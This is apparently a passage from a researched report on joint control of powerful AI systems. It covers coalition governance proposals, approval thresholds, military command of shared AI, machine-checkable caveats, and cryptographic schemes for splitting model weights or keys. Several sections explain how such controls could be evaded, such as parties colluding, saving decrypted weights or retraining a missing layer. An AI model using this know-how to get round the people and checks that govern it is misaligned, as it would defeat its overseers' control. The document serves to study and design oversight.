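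MacAskill's main reason for the project is that it could slow down or pause at a dangerous moment without a competitor overtaking it, if it had even a temporary monopoly. To help secure that monopoly, members would agree not to train frontier models elsewhere without the project's approval, and outsiders who cooperated would get equity and access to the models. His other main reason is to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), because its leader could use it to become a dictator. He thinks a coalition of democracies is safer than a single democracy, because each member would fear losing power to the others and insist on checks.

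### Objections to the plan, and MacAskill's replies

Sharing the project among nine governments gives spies more targets. MacAskill accepts that more participants could make security harder than in a purely American project, but he argues that governments would probably protect the weights better than private companies do, that a project without close competitors can afford to spend more on security, and that outsiders with a stake in its success have less reason to steal from it. Dividing the weights also helps, but mostly while the model is in storage. To run the model, each data centre has to reassemble the weights in some form. The plan spreads data centres over several countries, which stops the United States from seizing everything but also creates more places where the weights could be stolen, however well the stored files are protected.

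MacAskill concedes that the United States would dominate the project and that most of the world's people would have little say in it. He defends the plan as better than the alternative he expects, which is AGI under American control with no formal role for anyone else. For an ally, a 52% American share with a check on major decisions is clearly better than a 100% share, but only if the check works, and he admits that the United States might not tolerate foreign kill switches. In a milder version, each founder could own a fixed fraction of the chips and have the power to destroy only those. An American government that broke the agreement would then keep all of its own chips, which might be half the total.

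Like the first Intelsat agreement, the treaty would be temporary, and members would have to replace it by 2045. I doubt this promise would be worth as much as it was in 1964. Everyone then expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies could count on a better bargaining position later. Forethought acknowledges in its history that an American lead in AI might grow instead, in which case the United States would have less reason to give up votes.

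The hardest question is whether the United States would join at all. MacAskill argues that joining would let the country share the cost, recruit researchers who might refuse to work on a purely national project, and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also apply pressure. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the lithography machines that chip factories need, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The allies have more leverage over AI than they had over satellites, where the United States depended on no foreign technology.

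MacAskill agrees that such threats look far-fetched today. He expects governments to act differently if they believe that AGI is close and will soon lead to superintelligence, but he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. He has also become less sure that the project is desirable since he first drafted the plan, partly because he now expects a milder acceleration of AI progress. The plan makes most sense as a draft to keep ready in case some event suddenly changes political opinion.

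### A European laboratory and a US–Chinese council

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. It combines public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reported that the laboratory will be non-profit and that private partners have promised €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reported initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

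The private contribution comes from the chip designer AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits and includes money, computing power and engineering help, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. The governments are considering adding up to 100 million hours of processor time a year for five years, equal to about 11,400 chips running day and night. They are working with the Commission on a consortium to share this computing, while a separate entity will be responsible for the laboratory. An advisory committee of scientists will help choose the laboratory's leaders and its first research topics.

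In this arrangement, the governments' main power is to grant or refuse computer time. This lets them decide which models the laboratory can train, but doesn't give them a vote on each later use of a finished model. The laboratory is also meant to practise open science. If this includes publishing the weights, anyone with enough chips will be able to run its models, and a voting rule for running them would be pointless. That may be sensible for a laboratory that wants to spread its discoveries, but it would be a terrible arrangement for the hospital model.

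The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, wants governments to prevent certain models from existing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would govern the agreement and could later admit other powerful states. The council would start small because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to consent to a change. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and compliance checks.

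Scher and colleagues propose a coalition that would restrict AI training according to the number of operations used. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need the coalition's approval and would have to accept monitoring. Training below 10²² would be unrestricted. The coalition would also restrict some research and track advanced chips. MacAskill would let countries train models outside his proposed project without its approval, using up to 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

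On a council of two, a majority is the same as unanimity, so under either rule the United States and China would each have a veto. Either country could block a training run that needs approval, which MIRI would consider the safe outcome, but either could also block punishment for a violation, leaving the violator free to continue. Scher and colleagues partly avoid this problem by supporting independent American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, so neither country would need the other's permission to look for violations. Each could also still act outside the council on what it found.

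Only Intelsat for AGI would have authority over a model's weights, deployment and shutdown. EFAI would fund and equip a laboratory. The MIRI council would restrict what others may train and, at least at first, would have no model of its own. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions, and such a project would need voting rules like MacAskill's.

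### Choosing a threshold for four parties

The hospital parties have equal votes, so they only have to decide how many approvals to require. A higher threshold stops more misuse but blocks more legitimate work. To see how much, suppose each party approves a proper request with probability 0.95. It might fail to approve the other 5% because its official is away or misunderstands the request. Suppose also that each party approves a request for misuse with probability 0.05, and that the four parties decide independently.

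Under a three-of-four rule, a proper request succeeds if three or all four parties approve it. The probability that all four approve is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. Any one of the four parties could be the only one to refuse, so the probability of exactly three approvals is 4 × 0.95³ × 0.05, or 17.1%. The total probability of success is 98.6%. The same method gives the other results.

| Approvals required | Proper requests that succeed | Misuse that gets through |
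|---|---|---|
| Two of four | 99.95% | 1.4% |
| Three of four | 98.6% | 0.05% |
| Four of four | 81.5% | 0.0006% |

Requiring three approvals instead of two seems worthwhile, because it cuts misuse by a factor of 29 and blocks only a little over 1% of proper requests. Requiring a fourth cuts misuse by a further factor of 77, but there is very little misuse left to prevent, and another 17% of proper requests are blocked. If engineers make 200 proper requests in the 180 days, the parties would block about three of them under three-of-four and 37 under four-of-four. In a hospital network, some of those 37 could be urgent repairs.

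The misuse figures apply to a single attempt. Someone who could submit 100 different harmful requests without making the parties suspicious would have a 76% chance of getting at least one approved under two-of-four and a 4.7% chance under three-of-four. The parties should therefore treat a refused request as a warning and look more closely at whoever made it.

These numbers are all invented, and real parties may well be less reliable. If each party approved only 80% of proper requests, 82% of those requests would succeed under a three-of-four rule and only 41% under a four-of-four rule.

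The assumption that the parties decide independently is a bigger problem than the exact probabilities. The four parties read the same news and may rely on the same technical assessment from D. During a wave of attacks on hospitals, all of them would be under pressure to approve anything that looked like a defence. Suppose that all four approve 1% of harmful requests because these are so well disguised or arrive at such a moment, and that they decide independently about the rest, with each still approving 5% of harmful requests overall. Misuse then gets through in 1.03% of cases under three-of-four, about 21 times as often as with full independence, and in 1.00% under four-of-four. Requiring the fourth approval blocks almost no further misuse, because the fourth party nearly always approves the harmful requests that the other three approve. In the extreme case, where all four always vote alike,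 every threshold lets through 95% of proper requests and 5% of misuse, as if one party decided alone.

Pressure on a single party also makes the vote less reliable. If D copies A's vote for fear of retaliation, a request needs only the approval of A and either B or C, even though the agreement still formally requires three votes of four. Proper requests then succeed 94.8% of the time, down from 98.6%, and misuse gets through in 0.49% of cases, ten times as often as before.

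Making the parties' judgements independent would help more than requiring a fourth approval. Each party should have its own engineers examine a request, and should record its vote before seeing the others'. At least one should work from evidence that D didn't supply. With those precautions, three-of-four is a reasonable rule for starting a run. Unanimity makes more sense for changing the list of permitted uses, because the parties will rarely need to change it and can usually wait a week and ask again.

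## Putting AI systems under a coalition's military command

The parties can vote on whether to run a model, but they cannot vote on every instruction it receives. Someone has to give orders from hour to hour, perhaps to a system that belongs to another country. Military coalitions have long put one country's troops, ships and aircraft under another's command, and their rules are a natural starting point for shared AI.

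### What a country lends and what it keeps

NATO's term "command and control" covers the authority, responsibilities and activities of commanders who direct and coordinate forces, according to the Multinational Capability Development Campaign's *Multinational Multi-Domain Command and Control Interoperability* (2024). A country that joins a NATO operation hands over only part of that authority.

Under NATO doctrine, full command covers every aspect of operations and administration, and only a force's own country can have it. A coalition commander usually gets operational control, which is the authority to direct the assigned forces in specific missions, normally limited by function, time or place. Tactical control is narrower and covers the detailed, usually local, direction of movements needed for a task. A country's formal handover of the agreed level of authority is called a transfer of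 authority.

Suppose a country sends a company of engineers to repair bridges in one province for six months. The coalition commander, who has operational control, chooses the bridges. A local officer with tactical control tells the engineers which road to take and when. Operational control doesn't let the commander use parts of the company separately. It also doesn't by itself include control of supply or administration, and the country can still withdraw the engineers.

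Operational control suits an AI system fairly well. The commander would instruct the model within the mission, while its owner would keep the power to retrain it or copy its weights. The comparison with troops fails when the owner wants the system back. Engineers stop repairing bridges for the coalition once they go home, but the coalition could keep using any copy of the weights left on its servers.

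### Who gives the orders

US joint doctrine describes three ways to organise a coalition's command. In a lead-nation command, one country provides the commander and most of the staff, as Australia did in East Timor in 1999. In a parallel command, each country or group of countries keeps its own commander, and the commanders coordinate. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American general and a Saudi prince commanded separate parts of the coalition this way. In an integrated command, a multinational staff works under one commander, as in NATO's permanent headquarters.

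The choice of command structure affects how much of an AI system the countries need to share. Verma, Calo and colleagues (2019) note in *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* that partners can cooperate by training a model, exchanging their models' conclusions, or coordinating their actions. Under a parallel command, each country could keep its own model and share only conclusions. This protects the weights, but if two models give different answers about whether a vehicle is hostile, no commander has the authority to decide between them. A lead nation could make that decision quickly, but it would probably own the model too, so the others would depend on its honesty. An integrated command comes closest to shared control, but it needs the most agreement beforehand.

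Whatever the command structure, countries set national caveats, which are limits on how the coalition may use their forces. In Afghanistan, for instance, Germany kept most of its troops in the north. To apply its caveats, a country often places an officer in the coalition's headquarters who can refuse a task on its behalf. In air operations, this officer is called the red card holder.

### One request, and everyone who can refuse it

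Suppose governments A, B and C send troops on a joint operation, and an intruder gets into the computers of their field hospital. A owns an AI system that finds intruders and cuts them off. B hosts the system on its servers, and C, which runs the hospital, has the network records that the system needs. A has given the coalition commander operational control, with the caveat that the system must not break into computers outside the coalition's networks. A request would go through these steps:

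1. The commander's staff draft the task, which is to find the intruder and isolate the infected machines. The commander can drop it if the legal adviser objects.
2. A's red card holder compares the task with A's caveat. If the staff have also asked the system to break into the intruder's own server, he refuses that part.
3. C decides whether to release the records. It may fear that its partners will use them for something else.
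4. B loads the task onto its servers. It can refuse because its law forbids the task or because it needs the servers, and it can also simply switch them off.
5. The model may decline the task because of its training. No officer takes this decision, and the developer that caused the refusal may not be part of the coalition.
6. The system proposes to disconnect twelve machines. C's officer at the hospital can refuse to disconnect one that monitors patients.

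C's fear in the third step has a precedent. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) says that Turkey may have targeted Kurdish forces using intelligence shared for operations against Islamic State.

In an ordinary coalition, a country can use a red card to withdraw its forces from a task, but another country may still carry it out. If one air force won't bomb a bridge, another can. Here A, B and C each supply something the others lack, so each can veto the task even though no voting rule grants a veto. If each independently consents to 95% of proper requests, about 86% (0.95³) go ahead. Adding a second, equally willing host would raise this to 90%, but that host would need its own copy of the weights, which could be stolen.

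### Two keys for air strikes in Bosnia

The best-known test of joint approval under time pressure is the "dual key" that the United Nations and NATO used in Bosnia from 1993 to 1995. The UN had peacekeepers on the ground, NATO had aircraft, and both had to agree before the aircraft could attack (a two-of-two rule).

UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali kept the decision on air strikes, but in 1994 he let his special representative, Yasushi Akashi, approve close air support, meaning attacks to protect peacekeepers in danger. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Akashi angered American officials by vetoing several requests from Lieutenant General Rupert Smith, the UN commander in Bosnia. Boulden argues in *NATO and the United Nations During UNPROFOR* that NATO brought another layer of political decision-making as well as aircraft, and that this made it harder for the UN to remain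 impartial.

The UN had good reason to hesitate, because its soldiers, unlike NATO's pilots, were within reach of Bosnian Serb forces. *Operation Deliberate Force*, an unofficial history, reports that NATO bombed an ammunition depot at Pale on 25 and 26 May 1995 with the approval of both organisations, and that Bosnian Serb forces responded by taking UN hostages.

In July, Bosnian Serb forces attacked Srebrenica, a town that the UN had declared a safe area. According to a United Nations report on the town's fall, requests for close air support on 6 and 8 July were discouraged. NATO aircraft did not bomb the attackers until the afternoon of 11 July, and the town fell that day. Bosnian Serb forces then murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

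The second key was only partly responsible for the delay. The UN's reluctance held up the requests, and the UN might have been just as reluctant with its own aircraft while its soldiers were exposed. But under the two-of-two rule, NATO could not act, even when it was willing, until the UN agreed, and the UN's agreement had to come through several people.

American officials wanted to give the UN's authority over air power to Smith, according to the Los Angeles Times. This would have bypassed Boutros-Ghali, Akashi and General Bernard Janvier, who commanded all the peacekeepers in the region. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 July 1995 from the Secretary-General* (1995), Boutros-Ghali announced a smaller change that kept both keys. He passed his authority over air strikes to Janvier. Akashi passed his authority over close air support to Janvier, who could delegate it to Smith. Boutros-Ghali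 also told Akashi to make UN personnel less vulnerable to retaliation and hostage-taking.

A month later, after shells killed dozens of people at a market in Sarajevo, Smith turned the UN's key while Janvier was away. NATO's campaign ran from 30 August to 14 September, with bombing on twelve days, according to *Operation Deliberate Force in Bosnia, 1995*. Earlier attacks had hit single tanks or missile sites. In an excerpt in the FAMA Collection's *NATO Air Strikes*, the American negotiator Richard Holbrooke recalls that the new strikes were massive and that planners had picked the targets months in advance.

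The delegation probably helped, but other things had changed too. Fewer peacekeepers were within reach of hostage-takers, the UN had a new artillery force, and Srebrenica had hardened opinion in Western capitals, so it's unclear from Bosnia how much time the delegation saved. The case still shows that people can make joint approval quicker without lowering the threshold, by giving each key to someone near the events and preparing the options beforehand.

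The hospital agreement could use the same remedy. Suppose an urgent repair needs approval from three of the four parties, and each party needs the consent of three officials. If each official has a 90% chance of answering in time, each party has a 73% chance (0.9³). The repair then has a 70% chance of getting its three approvals in time. If each party lets one duty officer decide, that chance rises to 95%. The repair still needs three parties, but each party's vote now depends on one person's judgement.

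### What AI adds to the problem

In Bosnia, the two organisations argued for days. An AI system can find a target, or an intruder in a network, and propose a response within seconds. Lin-Greenberg argues that this leaves allies too little time to bargain over decisions as they normally do, and that an enemy's use of AI shortens the time further.

NATO has faced a milder version of this problem. Before 1978, analysts expected the Warsaw Pact to need 30 days to prepare an invasion, which gave NATO's leaders a week to decide on a response. When the estimate fell to 14 days, they had four days to decide. NATO gave its senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures and practised its alerts. It later considered letting lower-level commanders launch missile interceptors without asking their superiors, because a missile would arrive before they could finish consulting.

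Lin-Greenberg recommends the same approach, which he calls pre-delegation, for operations at machine speed. He admits that junior commanders may use force in ways their governments did not want, and that enemies would have more opportunities to deceive them. A forged video order is more dangerous if the officer who receives it can act without checking with anyone. Pre-delegation is easiest to defend for defensive, reversible actions. Disconnecting a computer usually qualifies, but a missile strike does not.

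An AI system can also change much more than a frigate does while on loan, because its owner may retrain it or it may keep learning in the field. The red card holder's earlier tests are then of little use, as with an untested update to the hospital model. International law requires states to review new weapons before using them, and Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that retraining should trigger a new review, because the reviewed system is no longer the one in use.

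Allies also have different rules on autonomy. American policy requires autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" when troops use them, while Australia requires an identifiable officer to be accountable for each function that uses AI. The two rules are compatible, but a system that satisfies one may not satisfy the other. The rules can also change during an operation. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, but by November Blycha and colleagues had found no public evidence that it had done so.

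Public opinion also varies by country. In a survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 74% of South Koreans and 72% of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans. South Korea and Germany host large American bases, so their governments might object if an ally used such weapons from their territory.

Responsibility is the least settled issue. Each state is responsible for the conduct of its own forces, but the field hospital's system combines A's model, B's servers and C's records under a coalition commander's order. If it disconnects the wrong machine and a patient dies, each government can blame another's contribution. The US Air Force still treats the legal question as open. Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare* invites research on what defines an autonomous system's nationality and how that affects state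 responsibility. According to its summary of a 2025 thesis by Lieutenant Commander Lars Okmark, a ship is expected to have a crew under the law of the sea, so the status of a crewless ship is uncertain. A model on another country's server is even harder to assign to a state.

### Shared systems since 2020

Lin-Greenberg also expected allies to struggle to share the technology itself. Some would have military AI and others would not, their data would be in incompatible formats, and they would hesitate to reveal sensitive material. An enemy could damage a model that all the allies used by corrupting the data of the one with the weakest security.

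AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, has since shown that close allies can overcome some of these obstacles. In an April 2023 trial in England, the three countries flew drones together to detect and track military targets. The British government reported that they exchanged AI models and retrained them during flight. In December 2023 the three countries announced plans to use common algorithms on their maritime patrol aircraft to process data from each country's sonobuoys, the floating sensors that listen for submarines.

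The trial is good evidence that the exchange works technically. It provides little evidence about command, because nobody had to decide whether to attack a real target, and the three countries trust one another unusually well. AI systems were also retrained in flight, so changes after transfer are a practical problem.

In 2025 NATO instead bought a system for its own headquarters, a version of Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir, to combine battlefield data and support planning and targeting. A common purchase helps members that couldn't build such a system, and no single member has to lend its own. However, members decide what data to contribute, and the alliance depends on a supplier based in one member country.

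Allies already have procedures for connecting their networks. In Afghanistan, NATO built a network that let forces from more than three dozen countries exchange battlefield information, and the Multinational Capability Development Campaign describes joining, membership and exit instructions for later networks of this kind. These procedures could help B host A's system, but they cover how information moves between countries, not which tasks a country will allow.

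### Caveats that a machine can check

A red card holder can read only a few requests an hour. If a system takes thousands of actions in that time, software has to check most of them against the caveats. The caveats must therefore be machine-readable, meaning written as rules that a program can apply. A's caveat might become a list of the coalition's network addresses and a rule that blocks actions involving any other address.

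American and British researchers in a joint military programme studied requests by one coalition partner to use another's drone, camera or AI model (Cunnington, White and de Mel, 2019, *Synthetic Ground Truth Generation for Evaluating Generative Policy Models*). Each asset has limits that apply at particular times. Some are physical, such as where a drone may fly. Others concern security, such as which database entries a partner may read, or trust, such as a rule that a face-recognition model may be shared only with a partner whose trust score is high enough.

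Because real military data was scarce, the researchers generated their own. They combined 15,625 sets of weather conditions with four environments and two missions to get 125,000 mission instances. Their software could label each request as approved or rejected, using logic that the user supplies. A program that predicts these labels correctly has therefore learned rules its testers wrote, and real governments' rules may be vaguer or contradict one another.

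The researchers expected conditions to change too quickly for people to write every rule. In the design by Verma and colleagues, people give a device general guidance and the device generates its own detailed rules, for example when a new partner joins. This is risky for national caveats, because a parliament that forbids its country's drones to cross a border has not agreed to let the drones make exceptions. Generated rules should therefore be able to tighten a caveat but never loosen it.

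Later proposals put the limits in a fixed document. *Policy Cards* (2025) includes a card for an AI assistant that helps a coalition coordinate drones. The card prohibits the assistant from using force autonomously, requires it to refer the choice of targets to a person, and requires a permanent record whenever somebody overrides a rule. This shows that the format can express such limits, but not that a system would obey them in the field, which is much harder to show.

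The most detailed proposal is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026. Each country would register its AI system and link it to a responsible person or organisation. An officer would write the mission plan as usual, but pair its paragraphs with rules that software can apply. Before each action, a component called the legal interlock would check the rules and allow the action, deny it or refer it to a person. For some kinds of attack, the plan could require separate approval from a commander and a legal officer.

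Between allies, a contract would record each country's caveats, and both systems' interlocks would apply them. If C's system sent A's a request to break into an outside computer, A's interlock would block it, and C's should too. AULA also partly addresses retraining, because an unauthorised update could end the system's authority. But it would detect the update only at the next check of the system's identity, so the system might act before then. A component that learns from an officer's past decisions could narrow the system's authority but not widen it, which avoids the danger of the system writing its own exceptions.

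The interlock is also meant to work when communications fail. Blycha and colleagues describe a fictional exercise in which a search-and-rescue drone flies through mountains that block its radio link. An onboard chip holds four of the mission's rules and checks each manoeuvre against them, with or without a link. The control centre applies two other rules once the link returns. If the drone stays out of contact, its authority ends at limits fixed before launch, which can cover the mission's area and duration.

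An order to stop can't reach the drone while the link is down. If the plan allows three hours out of contact and the government withdraws permission ten minutes after the link fails, the drone may keep flying for another two hours and fifty minutes. A shorter limit reduces this delay, but it may end a rescue because a mountain blocked the drone's signal. The plan must also specify what the drone does when its authority ends, since an aircraft can't safely stop in midflight.

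AULA is still a design, and Blycha and colleagues say its safety claims need a formal specification and an account of the attacks it must withstand. They are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare the harm done by AI agents with and without AULA, but have not published results, and they report no military field trial. They acknowledge that two countries' software may not run the same rules identically. In that case the written contract governs and the systems compare their records afterwards, which may be enough for a commercial dispute but is too late to prevent a wrongful attack.

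Some caveats cannot be written as rules. Blycha and colleagues leave it to the commander and the legal officer to judge whether an attack distinguishes soldiers from civilians and whether the expected harm is proportionate. The field hospital also needs human judgment, though on a smaller scale. A program can check that every machine the system wants to disconnect is on the coalition's list, but it may not detect that a surgeon is using one of them. C's officer at the hospital should therefore keep the right to refuse a disconnection, even if this slows the system down.

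## Splitting a model or its keys so that no party can run it alone

Software can check votes and national caveats before an AI system acts, but a party with a usable copy of the weights can avoid those checks by running the model elsewhere. To enforce the three-of-four rule, the hospital parties must therefore make it impossible, or at least very expensive, for any two of them to run the model.

### Sharing the key to the weights

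The cheapest method is to encrypt the model's weights, which makes them unreadable without a secret number called the key, and then divide the key among the parties. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better way to divide a key than cutting it into pieces. If the key were cut into four quarters, the parties would need all four to recover it, and each quarter would make the rest easier to guess.

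In Shamir's scheme, the secret is the constant term of a polynomial and each party receives the polynomial's value at one point, as *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) explains. A three-of-four rule needs a polynomial with an x² term. Suppose the key is 11 and the polynomial is f(x) = 11 + 5x + 3x², where 5 and 3 are random. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The shares are:

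- Party 1: 11 + 5 + 3 = 19, which leaves 2.
- Party 2: 11 + 10 + 12 = 33, which leaves 16.
- Party 3: 11 + 15 + 27 = 53, which leaves 2.
- Party 4: 11 + 20 + 48 = 79, which leaves 11.

Party 4's share happens to equal the key, but party 4 has no way of knowing that.

Any three points determine a curve of this kind, so three parties can work out its value at x = 0, which is the key. If parties 1, 2 and 4 take part, they multiply their shares by 8/3, −2 and 1/3. These multipliers depend only on which parties take part, so they aren't secret. The sum is 16/3 − 32 + 11/3 = −23. Adding 17 twice, which changes nothing modulo 17, gives the key, 11.

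Two parties learn nothing about the key. Parties 1 and 2 know that the curve passes through 2 and 16, but exactly one such curve exists for every possible key from 0 to 16. If the key were 0, for example, 13x + 6x² would fit both shares. They can do no better than guess, which has a one-in-17 chance of success here, but a real key typically has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

Key sharing prevents any two parties, or a thief who copies the file, from reading the stored weights. It takes almost no computation or storage because the key is tiny. The parties can still open the file if one of them loses its share, but if two lose theirs, nobody can open it again.

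Whoever creates the shares knows the key, so the parties should use a known protocol for generating the key jointly, in which nobody sees the whole key. B and C also have to trust D to delete the original weights, because encrypting one copy leaves the others usable. They can watch D's engineers wipe the disks, but they can't be sure that no other disks hold a copy.

The main weakness is that a computer normally needs the decrypted weights to run the model, and once one party holds them, control is no longer shared. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format with this limit. A stolen file is useless by itself, but an authorised user decrypts the weights on an ordinary computer to run the model. If A's computer does this after a proper vote on day 1, A can save the decrypted weights and run the model from then on without another vote.

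### Splitting the model itself

In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and colleagues proposed dividing the weights instead of the key. A neural network processes its input in layers, each passing its results to the next. If Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest, Alice runs her layer and sends the results to Bob, who finishes the calculation. Neither can run the model alone, and the split needs hardly any extra computing, but they have to exchange data for every request.

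Alice and Bob can each read their own part, so the security of the split depends on how hard it is to rebuild the other part. Martic and colleagues measured this with a test they call model completion. They trained a model, replaced one layer with random numbers, and retrained the model until it performed as well as before. The hardness of completion is the expected number of retraining steps, using the fastest method available, divided by the number of original training steps. A hardness of 1 means that retraining takes as many steps as training from scratch, and the closer it is to 0, the less protection the missing layer gives. The test assumes a thief who has all the training data and every other layer.

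They tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. They also tested three programs that learned by trial and error. Rainbow and A3C played Atari games, and IMPALA learned 28 tasks in the three-dimensional worlds of DeepMind Lab. The ranges below show how the amount of retraining needed varied with the missing layer, using the better retraining method for each.

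| Model and task | Cost of full recovery, as a share of original training |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 39–44% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34–36% |
| Rainbow, Atari, without its stored experience | about 70% |
| Rainbow, Atari, with its stored experience | 39–52% |
| A3C, Atari | 11–66% |
| IMPALA, DeepMind Lab | 39–51% |

A thief who accepts a slightly worse model may need far less retraining. ResNet50 regained 90% of its gain from training in 2–15% of the steps that the original training took to reach that level.

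The game-playing programs were often harder to restore because they learn from their own play. With a layer missing, a program plays badly and has to rediscover which situations are worth learning from. Rainbow keeps a record of its last million moves, and a thief who also had that record could restore the program with much less training. The size of the missing layer mattered little. A3C's first layer has only 0.6% of its weights, but replacing it took 66% of the original amount of training, while replacing a later layer with 93% of the weights took 33%.

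These figures are upper bounds, because Martic and colleagues tried only a few retraining methods and thought much faster ones probably existed. They also warned that a thief might have recorded the data passing between the layers. In a real split, every party sees some of this data, and a party that saved it would have examples of what the missing part does.

Even if replacing the missing part of a model took 40% of the original training cost, that may not stop a government. If training the hospital model cost $100 million, a government that stole most of it could probably afford the $40 million needed to replace the rest. Splitting therefore works better against people who can't train a large model at all.

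The split between Alice and Bob also gives each of them a veto. A version that any three of four parties could run would require the parties to hold overlapping sets of pieces. Four parties form six pairs, so the engineers could cut the model into six pieces and withhold a different piece from each pair. Each party would hold three pieces. Any three parties would have the whole model, and any two would lack exactly one piece. Two colluding parties would therefore face roughly the problem in these experiments, where only one part is missing.

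Nobody appears to have repeated the model-completion test on a large language model. The closest result is in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that many participants run together, each holding one section. A thief could keep rejoining under new names to collect the sections one at a time. The paper's defence is to change neighbouring sections in ways that cancel out. Suppose one section multiplies by 6 and the next by 5, giving 30. Changing them to 12 and 2.5 still gives 30, but a thief who combines the old 6 with the new 2.5 gets 15. The real method uses large random matrices instead of single numbers. Changing the sections every 30 seconds slowed responses by only 3%.

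On language models with about half a billion and one billion weights, repairing a model made of mismatched sections took at least 60% of the text needed to train it from scratch. This is encouraging, but the models were small, and the thief had every section in scrambled form rather than missing one. The defence also assumes that an attacker controls a small fraction of the computers, but in the hospital case any two parties control half the votes and could combine their pieces on the same day, while all the pieces still match.

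### Computing on numbers that nobody can read

Two branches of cryptography let computers run a model without revealing its weights to anyone. Secure multi-party computation does this by keeping every number split into shares. In the earlier example, each party can double its own share without talking to the others. Any three of the new shares would then give 5, which is 22 modulo 17, so the parties have doubled the secret without learning it. They can add two secret numbers in a similar way.

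Multiplying two secret numbers is harder. If each party multiplies its share of one number by its share of the other, the results lie on a curve with an x⁴ term. Five points are needed to determine such a curve, but there are only four parties, so they would need a slower method that uses random numbers prepared in advance and more messages. The steps between a model's multiplications, such as comparing and rescaling numbers, also take many rounds of messages.

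No two parties can together read the weights or run the model by themselves, even while the others are using it. The parties still have to trust that no three of them will collude. Most published systems also assume that every party follows the protocol and only tries to learn from the data it sees, according to *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026). Guarding against a party that cheats adds considerable overhead.

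Speed is the main obstacle. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that PUMA, a three-party system, took about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 500-token description of one software flaw would take nearly 42 hours, and a model running nonstop for all 180 days would write about 100 of them. PUMA also relies on its three parties not colluding, but the hospital parties want protection against any two colluding. Adding a fourth party would slow the system further. In the fastest tests in *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to four raised the running time of one small network from 72 to 158 milliseconds and of another from 466 to 1,811 milliseconds.

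Homomorphic encryption lets a single computer calculate with encrypted numbers. In a toy version, the secret key is 101, and anyone encrypting a number adds a random multiple of 101 to it. The number 3 might become 3 + 7 × 101 = 710, and 4 might become 4 + 5 × 101 = 509. A computer that doesn't know the key can multiply these to get 361,390. The key holder divides that by 101 and gets a remainder of 12, which is 3 × 4. This version is easy to break, so real schemes also add a small random error to each number. The error grows with every multiplication, and the computer has to keep reducing it before it makes the answer wrong, which takes a lot of computation.

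For joint control, the parties could encrypt the weights this way and split the decryption key among themselves. The data centre would run the model without being able to read the weights, and the model's answers would be encrypted too. Three parties would then have to cooperate to decrypt each answer, using a method that doesn't reveal their shares of the key. Every answer would therefore need their approval, and a party that stole the data centre's files couldn't use them.

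Current systems have become much faster, but mostly at handling encrypted requests from users rather than encrypted weights. Designers can encrypt either one (*Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data*, 2025). *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports taking 366 seconds to process a 128-token request with an 8-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds for a request of the same length on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times cover only reading the request, not writing the answer. In both systems the server can read the weights. Encrypting them too would be slower, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by an ordinary one.

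Neither branch works yet at the size of the leading models. Das and colleagues examined 62 systems from 2022 to 2026 and found that the largest model anyone had protected had 13 billion parameters, while some models in commercial use have more than a trillion. They estimate that a 70-billion-parameter model would take minutes to hours per token. These comparisons are rough, because only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems had published results that could be compared directly. The others differed in what they protected, what they counted or how they measured it.

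### Protecting the model inside a chip

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that keeps data and code from the machine's owner. The model runs there unencrypted, so it runs far faster than under the cryptographic methods. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) concludes that such environments are currently the only practical way to protect a language model while it runs.

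The parties also need proof that the protected part is running the right program, because a different program could ignore their votes. The hardware provides this proof through attestation. It computes a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Each party can then check the signature remotely and compare the fingerprint with that of the program it approved.

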